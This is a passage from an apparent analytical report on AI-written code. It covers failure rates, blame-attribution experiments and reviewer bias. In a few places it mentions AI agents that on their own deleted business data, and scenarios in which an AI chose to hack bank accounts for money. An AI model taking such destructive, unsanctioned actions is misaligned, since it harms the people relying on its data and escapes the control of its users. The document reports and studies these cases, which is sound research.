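Tests of newer models often lack a human comparison too. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave four Claude models 26 programming tasks that tend to produce security weaknesses. Opus 4.8 did best, with no scanner findings in 54% of its first drafts, and Haiku 4.5 did worst, with 31%. The newer Sonnet 5 did worse than Sonnet 4.6. No programmers attempted the same tasks, so the results don't show whether people would have done better or worse than the models.

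### Rate and volume

Even with a reliable human baseline, people can misread a rise in failures. Suppose the bookshop merges 100 changes a month and 4% of them cause a failure, the industry benchmark in DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report*. The shop has four failures a month. If it then adopts coding agents and merges 300 changes a month at the same failure rate, it has 12. Its customers have three times as much trouble, although each change is as safe as before. Even if the agents were better than Marta and only 3% of the changes failed, there would be nine failures a month.

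The volume of AI-written code has grown quickly. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the subject, Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from more than a quarter in late 2024. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week containing no human-written code.

At that scale, AI will be involved in most failures even if it is no worse than people. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, AI writes 750 of them, and 4% of each kind fail. Then 30 AI-written changes and 10 human-written changes fail. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI-written code was behind three quarters of the company's failures, and many readers would conclude that AI was more error-prone.

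However, having the same failure rate per change does not excuse the company. The bookshop's customers care about how often the shop is down, not about the rate per change. Managers who triple the number of changes without adding reviewers, tests or backups are choosing to have more failures. Using AI causes the increase, but it would be just as large if they had hired enough programmers to write the extra code. The damage from each failure also matters, as Amazon's lost orders showed.

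### Production incidents in 2026

Most figures on production incidents come from companies with something to sell. The most alarming are in Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which uses two years of records on 22,000 developers. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Faros sells a platform that tracks engineering teams' work, and it recommends that companies track these same figures.

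The two increases are hard to reconcile. Faros also reports that developers merged 16.2% more pull requests. A team that started with 100 pull requests and ten incidents a month would now have about 116 pull requests and 15.8 incidents. Its incidents per pull request would rise by 36%, not 243%, unless the team had also become much smaller. The figures may come from different groups of companies, or a few teams that began with almost no incidents may have pushed up the average. The smaller increase is still worrying, but Faros makes a much stronger claim, that the risk per change has more than tripled.

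Pull requests also became 51.3% larger, and Faros has not yet adjusted for this. Bugs per pull request rose by only 28.7%, so bugs per changed line may have fallen.

Faros also did not compare AI-written code with human code. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own, and the rest came from developers who used AI to varying degrees. A team's period of highest AI use would usually be its most recent, so anything else that changed over those two years, such as job cuts, could have contributed to the decline. Faros calls the decline "an authoring problem, not a review problem", yet it found that teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review, and people presumably made the decision to skip it.

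In a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, 81% of 300 engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The independent research firm Coleman Parkes carried out the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), but Undo benefits if companies believe that AI-written code needs a lot of debugging.

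The 81% is the share of leaders who reported at least one incident linked to AI, not the share of AI-assisted changes that failed. If only one AI-assisted change in 1,000 caused an incident, a company that merged 2,000 of them in six months would still have an 86% chance of at least one. These were large companies, and nearly all of them would probably also report an incident linked to human-written code. The leaders also decided for themselves which incidents were linked to AI, and the Bluesky outages showed that people can be quick to make that link.

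DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports a less dramatic change. Many organisations' failure rates now differ from the 4% benchmark by up to three percentage points in either direction. DX concludes that AI amplified this variation but did not create it. If so, while using AI, some companies have had fewer failures per change and others have had more, which suggests that how a company uses the tools matters a great deal.

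*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), the most careful study of companies, examined what happens before code reaches production. It analysed 718 firms using data from Jellyfish, an engineering analytics company. Because firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare new adopters with other firms over the same period, which helps rule out general trends. Jellyfish reviewed the paper only to protect confidential information.

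After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Agents may have submitted worse code, or reviewers may have read it more suspiciously. Chen and Stratton conclude that review became a bottleneck, so much of the gain in coding speed did not lead to more finished software. A company that responds by reviewing less can expect more failures, even if its agents make no more mistakes per change than its programmers.

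## Experiments on whether people blame the AI or the human

Psychologists and economists have studied whom people blame for a failure by describing one to volunteers and changing one detail, such as whether a person's partner was an AI or a colleague. Two teams put an AI and a human in the same position, and both found that participants held the AI less responsible. There is only weak evidence that blaming an AI makes people more lenient towards the humans involved. None of these experiments tested software engineers, although one described an AI that deleted business data.

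### Leniency towards people who delegate to a machine

In 2017 Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a jump in fares that followed a competitor's bankruptcy. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies "can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether shifting blame to a machine works in *Hiding Behind Machines*.

Researchers had 149 people each solve ten logic puzzles in a laboratory at a German university. Each participant then chose whether to let their own answers decide if another participant earned a bonus, or to delegate. For 76 of them, delegating meant using another participant's answers, and for the other 73 it meant using an algorithm's. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

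The person whose bonus was at stake could then add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or take up to €4 away. They set an amount in advance for each possible case. If the answer turned out to be wrong, these were the average amounts:

| | Used their own answers | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| **Could delegate to a machine** | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |
| **Could delegate to a person** | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |

People were significantly more generous to someone who had delegated to a machine than to someone who had failed alone. Delegating to a person made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegators can shift blame to a machine but not to another human.

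That conclusion needs a comparison the paper does not report, between people who delegated to a machine and people who delegated to a person. The gap between the two groups is €0.47. Based on the published averages and spreads, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five if the kind of delegate made no difference. The experiment is suggestive, but it does not establish that delegating to a machine protects people better than delegating to a colleague. It also measured only how people treated the delegator, so it cannot show whether they blamed the machine.

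When the participants could delegate to the machine, 56% did so, compared with 46% who delegated to a person. That difference could also be due to chance, so they did not seem to be using the machine to avoid blame. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 people in Germany whether they would let an algorithm make staffing decisions. They were somewhat more willing to hand over dismissals than promotions, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid blame, but their distrust of algorithms had a stronger effect.

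### An AI with a name and a dog

A machine may make a better scapegoat if it seems to have a mind. Joo's 2024 paper, *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, examined this in three studies based on real failures. In one, a photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and in another, a hospital's algorithm put high-status people first in the queue for vaccines.

In Study 1, 180 people rated how capable each AI seemed of planning, feeling emotions and so on. They then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The ratings measured perceived mind on a seven-point scale, and for each extra point, people gave the AI about 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 fewer. This was only a correlation, so Joo next varied how human the AI seemed.

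Some of the 163 participants in Study 2 read that the vaccine AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. The others read about an unnamed program. This time, all participants rated how much they blamed each party separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read the human-like description blamed the AI about two thirds of a point more than the others did, but they did not blame the company significantly less.

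In Study 3, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to small children, and Joo returned to having participants divide up 100% of the responsibility. When the AI was named Tony and described as liking to play the guitar, participants assigned it more of the responsibility and the company less, though the company still got more than Tony. Joo tested those two changes with one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.04 and 0.045. The more usual two-tailed tests would give about 0.09, which is not significant by the normal standard.

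The company benefited only when participants had to divide a fixed amount. Joo suggests that separate scales may have made it harder for participants to distinguish the parties' roles. That is possible, but the result could also be simple arithmetic, since giving more of a fixed amount to one party leaves less for the others.

Suppose a participant thinks the company deserves 8 out of 10 for blame and an unnamed AI deserves 2. Asked to divide 100% between them, she gives the company 80% and the AI 20%. Another participant also rates the company 8, but she reads about Tony and rates him 4. Her ratings add up to 12, so the company's share is 8/12, or 67%, and Tony's is 33%. The company's share is 13 percentage points lower, even though both participants think it deserves the same amount of blame.

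| | Blame for the AI (0–10) | Blame for the company (0–10) | AI's share | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unnamed AI** | 2 | 8 | 20% | 80% |
| **"Tony"** | 4 | 8 | 33% | 67% |

Scapegoating requires that someone be relieved of blame, and a fixed total of blame guarantees this whatever the participants think. Joo advises caution because the results depend on the measure, and notes a similar discrepancy in an earlier study by Bocian and Dong.

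Dividing a fixed amount is still the right method when the total is fixed, as with a sum of compensation, but the total amount of blame usually isn't. For example, after the bookshop lost its customers' baskets, its owner could be angrier with the agent without being less angry with Owen.

Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues found little sign of a trade-off between blaming the AI and blaming the human when people rated each separately. In their 2024 paper, participants used an AI app to judge whether mushrooms in photographs were safe to eat. They then imagined that the app had made a mistake and that a friend had been poisoned. On a seven-point scale, the 501 people in the second study rated their own blame at 4.74 on average and the AI's at 4.63.

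How much participants blamed the AI was practically unrelated to how much they blamed themselves, with a correlation of 0.01. If they had blamed the AI to spare themselves, those who blamed it more should have blamed themselves less. Some people give everyone high ratings, which could hide this trade-off, but participants' ratings of themselves and of the developers were just as unrelated, so that habit was probably weak. Those who blamed the AI more tended to blame its developers more, with a correlation of 0.63. Blaming the app seems to have been partly a way of blaming its makers, as it was for many of Bluesky's critics.

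### More responsibility for a person with an AI partner

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against the idea that AI is an easy scapegoat. Its four studies, with 1,801 people, described a two-member team at a lender that had made a mistake with its customers' loans. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second employee. The scenarios did not say which member had caused the error.

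Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members. A score of 100 put all the responsibility on the human they were judging, 0 put it all on the partner, and 50 split it equally.

| The error | Whom participants judged | Score with a human partner | Score with an AI partner | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (Study 1) | Themselves | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
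| Falsified financial details (Study 2) | An employee | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| Wrong file numbers (Study 2) | An employee | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| Loans that clients could not afford (Study 3) | Themselves | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| Discriminatory lending (Study 4) | An employee | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| Discriminatory lending (Study 4) | Themselves | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

The human's score rose in every case, by 7 to 13 points. Nyilasy and colleagues' summary gives a rise of 14 for the falsified details, but their statistical tests match the lower figure. The score rose even when participants were judging themselves and could have blamed the AI without contradicting anything in the story.

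People did not always blame the human most. In Study 1, people with an AI partner gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, which was less than the 59% that people with a human partner gave that colleague.

The slider has the same weakness as Joo's percentages, since every point taken from the AI must go to the human. Suppose a participant would give each of two employees 6 out of 10 for responsibility, which puts the slider at 50. If she would still give the employee 6 but an AI partner only 4, the slider moves to 60, even though she judges the employee no more harshly. The studies are therefore good evidence that people hold an AI less responsible than a human in the same position, and weaker evidence that they treat its human partner unfairly.

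Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy, meaning how free someone seems to be to choose their actions. A clerk who follows orders gets less blame than a manager who acts on her own initiative. People may see an AI as more like the clerk because it works within limits that people set, and so they may expect its human partner to question and overrule it.

In Study 2, participants saw the human as having more autonomy when the partner was an AI. Statistically, this accounted for about 5 points of the average 12-point rise, leaving more than half of it unexplained. Even this doesn't prove that autonomy was a cause, because participants answered the autonomy questions after assigning responsibility and may have made one set of answers fit the other.

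Nyilasy and colleagues tested two other explanations. They found no sign that people took responsibility because AI threatened their sense of worth, or that the effect depended on how much of a mind people attributed to the AI.

The participants were also only imagining themselves at a bank. They risked nothing by accepting responsibility on a slider, while a real loan officer could lose her job. The researchers did not preregister the studies (publicly record their plans before collecting the data), so readers can't check whether they chose their analyses in advance. However, the result appeared in all four studies, and in three of them it was too large to put down to chance or a convenient choice of analysis. Study 1, with a p-value of 0.036, would be less convincing alone.

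*How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, summarises experiments by Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński on ethically questionable marketing decisions. Marketing managers who relied directly on an AI's recommendation felt more responsible and became less willing to go ahead. Other people also blamed them more than they blamed managers who had relied on a human team that used AI tools.

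A manager who works with only an AI, instead of a human team, has no other people to share the blame with. This could explain the result even if people have no special attitude to AI. The same would apply to a programmer like Owen if the shop replaced Marta with an agent, because he would be the only person named on the change.

### Who chose to do the harm

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) helps explain why results differ so much. Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself and had participants rate each party separately from 0 to 100. Every version involved hacking into bank accounts and stealing money. In some versions, a human gave the instruction and an AI did the hacking, while in others the human and the AI swapped roles.

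| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| A human told an AI to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| A human told an AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| An AI decided by itself to seek money, and chose hacking | 73 | 49 |
| An AI told a human to hack the accounts | 57 | 87 |
| An AI told a human to make money, and the human chose hacking | 26 | 94 |

An AI that carried out an explicit order got much less blame than the person who gave the order. When the AI chose the method itself, it got more blame than that person. Letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference, so blame depended on whether the AI had chosen the harmful step.

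Participants still blamed a human more for the same act. A person who chose to hack the accounts received a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. The gap was wider when the hacker was following orders, at 87 for a person and 47 for an AI. People apparently think an AI can't refuse an order, or at least not in the way a human can. The researchers recruited separate groups of volunteers at different times for these comparisons, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 40-point difference.

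Research on driving has produced mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

Carro and Lagnado also found that people can blame one party less because of another's involvement, even when they rate everyone separately. In one version, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame fell to 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system, although the user had done the same thing in both cases. Adding the AI's developer, a company that had skipped its security tests, also reduced people's ratings of the user but hardly changed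 those of the AI.

The comparison between separate groups again calls for some caution, but the drop is large. Joo's studies show that a fixed total can make people appear to blame a party less, but this result suggests that the reduction can also be real. People may blame each party less when a story involves more of them, as in the PocketOS deletion, which involved three suppliers.

### Mock jurors and the deleted business data

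Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a software failure. In this preregistered study, 199 Americans acted as jurors and each considered two of four cases. In one case, an AI deleted important business data without asking anyone. The victim, Mr V, managed the shared server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. The case clearly resembles PocketOS.

The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that provided the AI and the AI itself. Only 36% of jurors gave the AI any fault in either of their cases. They gave it some fault in 37% of the answers when it had deleted data, but in 16% when someone had used it to clone a voice for a fake kidnapping. This fits Carro and Lagnado's finding, because a person had planned the fake kidnapping but not the deletion.

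The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three. Three jurors had started with identical answers about a leaked manuscript:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At first, all three jurors** | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| **Juror A, without the AI** | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
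| **Juror B, without the AI** | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| **Juror C, without the AI** | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

When the AI could no longer be assigned fault, Juror A gave its whole share to the company that provided it. Juror B divided the fault among the other parties in the same proportions as before. Juror C assigned more fault to the victim and the user, and less to the company than when the AI could also be assigned fault.

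Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. How common it is depends on how one thinks that share should have been reassigned. Blame leaked in 73% of the answers that had faulted the AI if the company should have taken the AI's entire share, as with Juror A, and in 27% if the jurors should have kept the same proportions, as with Juror B.

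The 27% is better evidence that jurors were moving blame towards users and victims, because the higher figure includes people like Juror B who had not changed their minds about anyone. Even 27% may be too high, because people asked the same question twice often change their answers a little, and no group repeated the task with the AI still included.

These results complicate the worry that companies will hide behind their AI, because people who learn that the AI can't take the blame don't necessarily return all of it to the company. Some jurors shifted it to the person who had used the AI or lost the data, who may have had less control than the company over what the AI did. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although Mr V had been warned about his backups and could reasonably expect to bear some of the fault. After the AI was excluded, the jurors assigned him an average of 41%.

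### Why the results differ

The strongest pattern is that people blame whoever they think chose the harmful step. Participants in Feier and colleagues' study handed over a whole task and had no say in how the machine did it, whereas the human in Nyilasy and colleagues' scenarios was still part of the team and might have been able to step in. A programmer who uses a coding agent can be in either position. If she reads and approves each command, she resembles the bank employee, and people will probably hold her responsible. If the agent works alone overnight and chooses to delete a database, people are more likely to blame the agent.

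This would also explain the argument over Kiro at Amazon. Employees emphasised the agent's choice, while Amazon emphasised the user's error, and the experiments suggest that readers would shift blame towards whichever one the account emphasised.

However, Hacker News commenters mostly blamed Crane, even though PocketOS's agent had chosen to delete the data. The user in Carro and Lagnado's study had made only an innocent request, whereas Crane had no recent backup of his own. The jurors' treatment of Mr V suggests that such a lapse counts heavily against a victim.

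People may also judge themselves differently from others. Bocian and Dong (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found that people attributed responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants also favoured themselves, but no more with an AI partner than with a human one. They took about 10 points less responsibility than they gave to another employee in the same position when the partner was human, and about 8 points less when it was an AI. The results may differ because the bank participants had not done anything wrong. They had only read that their team had made a mistake, so they had no guilt to escape.

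Nearly all of these experiments gave participants little or nothing to lose, unlike the people who might want to scapegoat an AI, such as an engineer facing dismissal or a company with a product to sell. The results show what people consider fair when they have no stake in the answer, but they are much weaker evidence of what a manager writes in a public statement after an outage.

How human the AI seems probably matters less than Joo's title implies. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people who thought the AI they used every day had more of a mind were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the cases. Joo's results may partly reflect autonomy, because the description of Tony also said that he "can make intentional decisions". Readers who blamed him more may have been responding to that rather than to the guitar. Still, coding agents apologise and explain themselves in the first person,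 and an agent that writes "I violated every principle" may get more blame than one that leaves only an error message.

Feier and colleagues collected their data in 2019 and Joo in early 2022, before coding agents were in common use. If perceived autonomy is the main influence on blame, people should blame agents more often as agents do more work alone. The person who started the agent might then escape blame more easily, even if that person had decided how much freedom to give it.

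Software engineers could also differ from the volunteers in these studies. They know what the tools can do, they can read the logs, and many have been trained in blameless review, so they may attribute a failure to the permissions and the missing backup rather than to the agent or its user. But they also have jobs and reputations to protect. A direct test would give engineers the same account of an outage, tell half that a colleague made the faulty change and the other half that an agent did, and have them rate separately how much the author, the reviewer and the company are to blame.

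## Whether reviewers judge code more harshly when it is labelled as AI-written

A reviewer who rejects an agent's pull request may be prejudiced against AI, or the code may be bad. To find out which, researchers show many reviewers the same code and tell each one, at random, that a person or an AI wrote it. If reviewers who are told Marta wrote the bookshop's clean-up job approve it more often than those who are told an agent did, the label explains the difference.

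Two experiments of this kind found a penalty for AI or for the people who use it. The latest and most relevant experiment, at a company where almost everyone writes code with AI, found none.

### Two experiments that found a penalty

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, had 37 computer science students judge 60 small code changes from public projects while lying in a brain scanner. Before each change, the students saw a photo of a man, a photo of a woman or a picture of a computer, which stood for an automated repair tool. The researchers gave each change one label for some students and a different label for the rest. People had written all of the changes.

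The students accepted 78.0% of the changes labelled as written by a machine, 79.7% of those labelled as by a man and 84.4% of those labelled as by a woman. Huang and colleagues describe this as a bias against machines, but most of the gap comes from the students accepting more of the changes attributed to women. If each label had about the same number of reviews, a difference as large as the one between the machine and the man would arise by chance about half the time.

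When asked afterwards to compare the two kinds of code, however, the students called the changes labelled as machine-written worse 23 times and better 8 times, although no machine had written any of them. The label seems to have affected what the students said about the code more than whether they accepted it. They were also judging the repair tools of 2020, which were far weaker than today's agents.

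Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, summarise a larger experiment with 1,026 engineers at a technology company. Each engineer read the same Python code and was told that a colleague had written it either with or without AI. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports that the engineers rated the colleague's competence at 6.80 on an 11-point scale without AI and 6.18 with it, which is 9% lower. Their ratings of the work itself hardly differed.

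Reviewers applied this penalty to the person rather than the code, much as Bluesky's critics blamed the company for vibe coding. Women who used AI lost 0.83 points, while men who used it lost 0.41. Reviewers who had never adopted the company's AI assistant deducted 0.90 points, while those who had adopted it deducted almost nothing. Only 41% of the company's engineers had tried the assistant after a year.

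### The experiment at Microsoft

If non-adopters cause the penalty, it should disappear where everyone uses AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code at least occasionally. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs, for 1,788 reviews in total.

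The researchers randomly described the code's author as either a Level 1 engineer, the most junior grade, or a much more senior Principal engineer. They also randomly varied the end of the commit message, a note that programmers attach to a change, to state either that AI had helped generate the code or that it had not. The participating engineers then rated the code's quality, readability and security, and the author's competence.

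The AI label lowered the author's rated competence by 0.034 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from a decrease of 0.130 to an increase of 0.061, so the result is consistent with no effect. The label also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code. Seniority affected both ratings, with the Principal title raising the author's rated competence by 0.178 standard deviations and the rating of the code by 0.148. Reviewers thought identical code was less readable and less secure when a junior engineer's name was on it.

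The experiment was large enough to rule out a penalty like the one Acar and colleagues found, which Butler and colleagues put at about 0.28 on their scale, but it could easily have missed a small one. Judging by the width of the interval, the researchers had about an 80% chance of detecting a true penalty of 0.14, but less than a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.05. The gap between the machine and the man in Huang and colleagues' experiment is about 0.05 on the usual conversion, so the Microsoft result doesn't contradict it.

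Nobody knows how many of the engineers noticed the AI label. Some clearly did, because they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the label, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. But if only half the engineers noticed it, the penalty among those who did could be as high as 0.26, close to what Acar and colleagues found. The author's job title was harder to miss, since it stayed at the top of the screen beside a photo, so visibility may explain some of the difference between the two labels' effects.

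Butler and colleagues did not preregister the experiment, and most of them work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and benefits if using them carries no stigma. Still, they published the exact wording of their questions, and the result fits what Acar and colleagues found among adopters. The experiment is weaker evidence about why there was no penalty, because the two companies differ in many ways besides their use of AI, and people who distrust AI may both avoid it and mark down those who use it.

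The label at Microsoft also described a human author who had used AI as a tool, so the result doesn't show how the same engineers would treat a pull request that an agent wrote and opened by itself, which is closer to what Huang's students thought they were seeing. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence on how reviewers' approval decisions differ between human and AI-authored pull requests.

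### More time, and different questions

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to study how 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reached their conclusions about code, which ratings alone do not show. The participants reviewed four Python files based on code from before October 2021, when AI coding tools were not yet in general use. The researchers added some faults and labelled certain passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI. Each of these passages carried the label for only some participants.

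Participants spent longer looking at passages labelled as AI-written. The label made little difference to the time spent on very short or simple passages, but it added about 5 seconds to the 15 that people spent on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a more complex 25-line passage. The jumps their eyes made between pauses were no shorter, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants read no more thoroughly.

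Suspicion is only one possible reason for the extra time. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some switched between the prompt and the code to check that they matched, which takes time even for someone who trusts AI. The label also highlighted the passage on screen. A label that said only "AI-generated" might have had a smaller effect. The researchers did not measure how many faults people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

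In interviews, 20 participants said they had applied the same standards to all the code. The other 12 (37.5%) had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and checked whether the code was readable and consistent with the rest of the project. Those who trusted it less focused on the logic. One developer thought tests would catch most human errors, whereas AI-written code "might pass those but still be logically wrong".

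### When different scrutiny is reasonable

In all these experiments the label was false or arbitrary, so any effect on people's judgement of the code was a mistake. At work the label is usually true, and a reviewer can use it to judge which errors to expect. Suppose 2% of human changes and 4% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault, and Owen catches half of these faults when he reviews all the changes in the same way. One human change in 100 and two agent changes in 100 still contain a fault after his review. To bring the agent's rate down to one in 100, he would have to catch three quarters of its faults, so he could reasonably spend longer on its code.

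The studies of error rates showed that whether agents make more mistakes than people depends on the agent and on what one counts. But even if the totals are equal, the kind of mistake can justify different checks. One game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said that when a person writes strangely complex code, he assumes there is a reason for it, but similar AI code immediately looks suspicious to him. He has a point, since a programmer who takes the trouble to write something odd often knows about a problem that the reviewer doesn't. It would still be a mistake to stop asking people for their reasons, as the example of the missing setting shows, where Owen gave Marta the benefit of the doubt.

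Some evidence suggests that labelling code as AI-written can improve a review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and others in which 28 developers had trouble recognising machine-generated code on their own. When the researchers told them that code was generated, they searched and checked more and repaired the code better.

Extra checking becomes prejudice when reviewers disregard what they find. A reviewer who reads an agent's code more closely, finds nothing wrong and approves it has treated the agent fairly. Giving the code a lower mark despite finding nothing wrong is prejudice, and so is thinking less of a colleague for using AI while rating her work just as highly. By this standard, Acar and colleagues found prejudice, while Khojah and colleagues mostly found caution. Some of that caution was probably misplaced, because some participants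 expected sound logic from AI and others expected faulty logic, and they can't all have been right about the same tools.

The same reasoning applies to seniority. Junior engineers may well make more mistakes on average, so a reviewer has reason to read their code carefully. The reviewers at Microsoft went further and gave the same code a lower rating.

### Silent and disclosed agents

Experiments with invented authors don't show what happens in real projects. Barrak and colleagues, who found similar rates of wasteful design in agents' and people's changes to infrastructure files, also compared how often projects merged those changes. They classed an agent's pull request as "disclosed" if the agent opened it from its own account or left its signature in the description. They classed it as "silent" if it came from another account, usually a developer's, and they recognised the agent's work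 from traces in individual commits.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Difference from people in the same project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 199,343 | 78.9% | – |
| **Silent agents** | 27,842 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| **Disclosed agents** | 10,779 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

Silent agents have the highest merge rate overall, but within the same project their changes are merged less often than people's. This is possible because developers use them mostly in projects with high merge rates. In projects with silent agents, 86.2% of people's changes were merged, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

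In a simple example of the reversal, one project merges 90% of human changes and 88% of agents' changes, while a stricter one merges 60% and 56%. If people send 50 changes to each, 75% of them are merged. If agents send 90 changes to the first project and 10 to the second, about 85% are merged, even though agents had a lower merge rate in both projects. Comparing merge rates within projects is therefore fairer. In a screened sample that limited the influence of very active projects, the gaps shrank to 2.1 points for silent agents and 8.4 for disclosed ones. Allowing for the type of change made no difference to either gap.

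Barrak and colleagues consider it possible that reviewers punish agents for disclosing that they are AI, but they also suggest that disclosed agents may work with less supervision. A developer who submits an agent's work under her own name has probably read it, corrected it and discarded the worst attempts, while an agent that opens its own pull request may be submitting a first attempt that nobody has seen. Reviewers could therefore prefer the developer's version even if they never saw the label.

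The word "silent" is also misleading, because the researchers found these agents through public traces that a reviewer could have seen too. Agents that left no trace were counted as human. The comparison is therefore mainly between two ways of submitting agents' work, and only partly between hidden and visible AI.

The figures for individual tools don't fit well with a general penalty for disclosing AI use. Projects merged 86.6% of Copilot's changes when a developer submitted them and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request itself. For Claude, the two rates were 88.3% and 89.8%, although reviewers who objected to visible AI would presumably object to Claude too. The mix of projects may have distorted these overall rates, but they suggest that how people use a tool matters at least as much as whether they disclose it.

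A closed pull request isn't always a rejection, either. Two of the researchers read 60 unmerged agent pull requests of the types that did worst. Another pull request had replaced 12 of them, and 6 were closed after objections to the approach or failed checks. Only 4 closures explicitly concerned the use of an agent. All 4 were among the 30 pull requests from disclosed agents, which is some evidence of open prejudice, or at least of a policy against agents. Nobody had recorded a reason for 27 of the 60 closures, so there could be more such cases.

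A project could find out whether the AI label makes reviewers harsher by having its review tool hide the label on a random half of agents' pull requests. Any difference in merge rates would be due to the label, because the same agents would have written both halves under the same supervision.

### What a penalty does to the record

Programmers who expect a penalty for using AI have a reason to hide their use, even if the penalty doesn't exist. Çıtak reports that in a survey of 919 engineers from the company that Acar and colleagues studied, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty had adopted the AI assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Most of the engineers expected little or no penalty. People who dislike AI might also expect others to dislike it, so the survey doesn't prove that fear kept anyone from using the tool. A field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*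 (Almog, 2025) gives better evidence of cause. Almog hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They followed the recommendations less often when their evaluator could see whether they had, and they did the job worse as a result.

Those workers avoided the AI's help, but a programmer can use it without disclosing it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined contributions that open-source maintainers had identified as low-quality AI work. Only 13.9% disclosed the use of AI at the start, and another 1.6% did so after somebody asked. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight ordinary scientific Python projects that requested disclosure and found it on 4.56% of pull requests in the median project.

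Shame probably doesn't explain most of this silence. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) analysed 14,300 commits, nearly all of which mentioned an AI tool. Claude's users credited it with writing code in about 80% of their commits, while Copilot's users did so in only 9%. Claude Code adds a credit line by default, so many people disclose because they haven't changed a setting. Those who disclosed tended to get constructive replies. Projects' rules can also conflict. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) quotes one project that rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed AI use, and another that makes contributors remove the lines crediting AI.

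Whatever the reason, incomplete records distort the question of who is at fault when software fails. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, AI writes half of them, and 4% of each half fail. Developers disclose AI in only 100 of the 500 AI-written changes, 4 of which fail. After each failure an investigator looks more closely and discovers the AI's part in the other 16 as well. Nobody investigates the changes that work, so the company's records look like this:

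| Author on record | Changes | Failures | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 116 | 20 | 17.2% |
| **People** | 884 | 20 | 2.3% |

AI appears more than seven times as likely to cause a failure, although the true rates are equal. Managers who see these figures will trust AI less, which gives developers another reason to hide their use of it.

If the developers conceal the AI's part even after a failure, the opposite error occurs, and the 16 failures count against people who didn't write the code.

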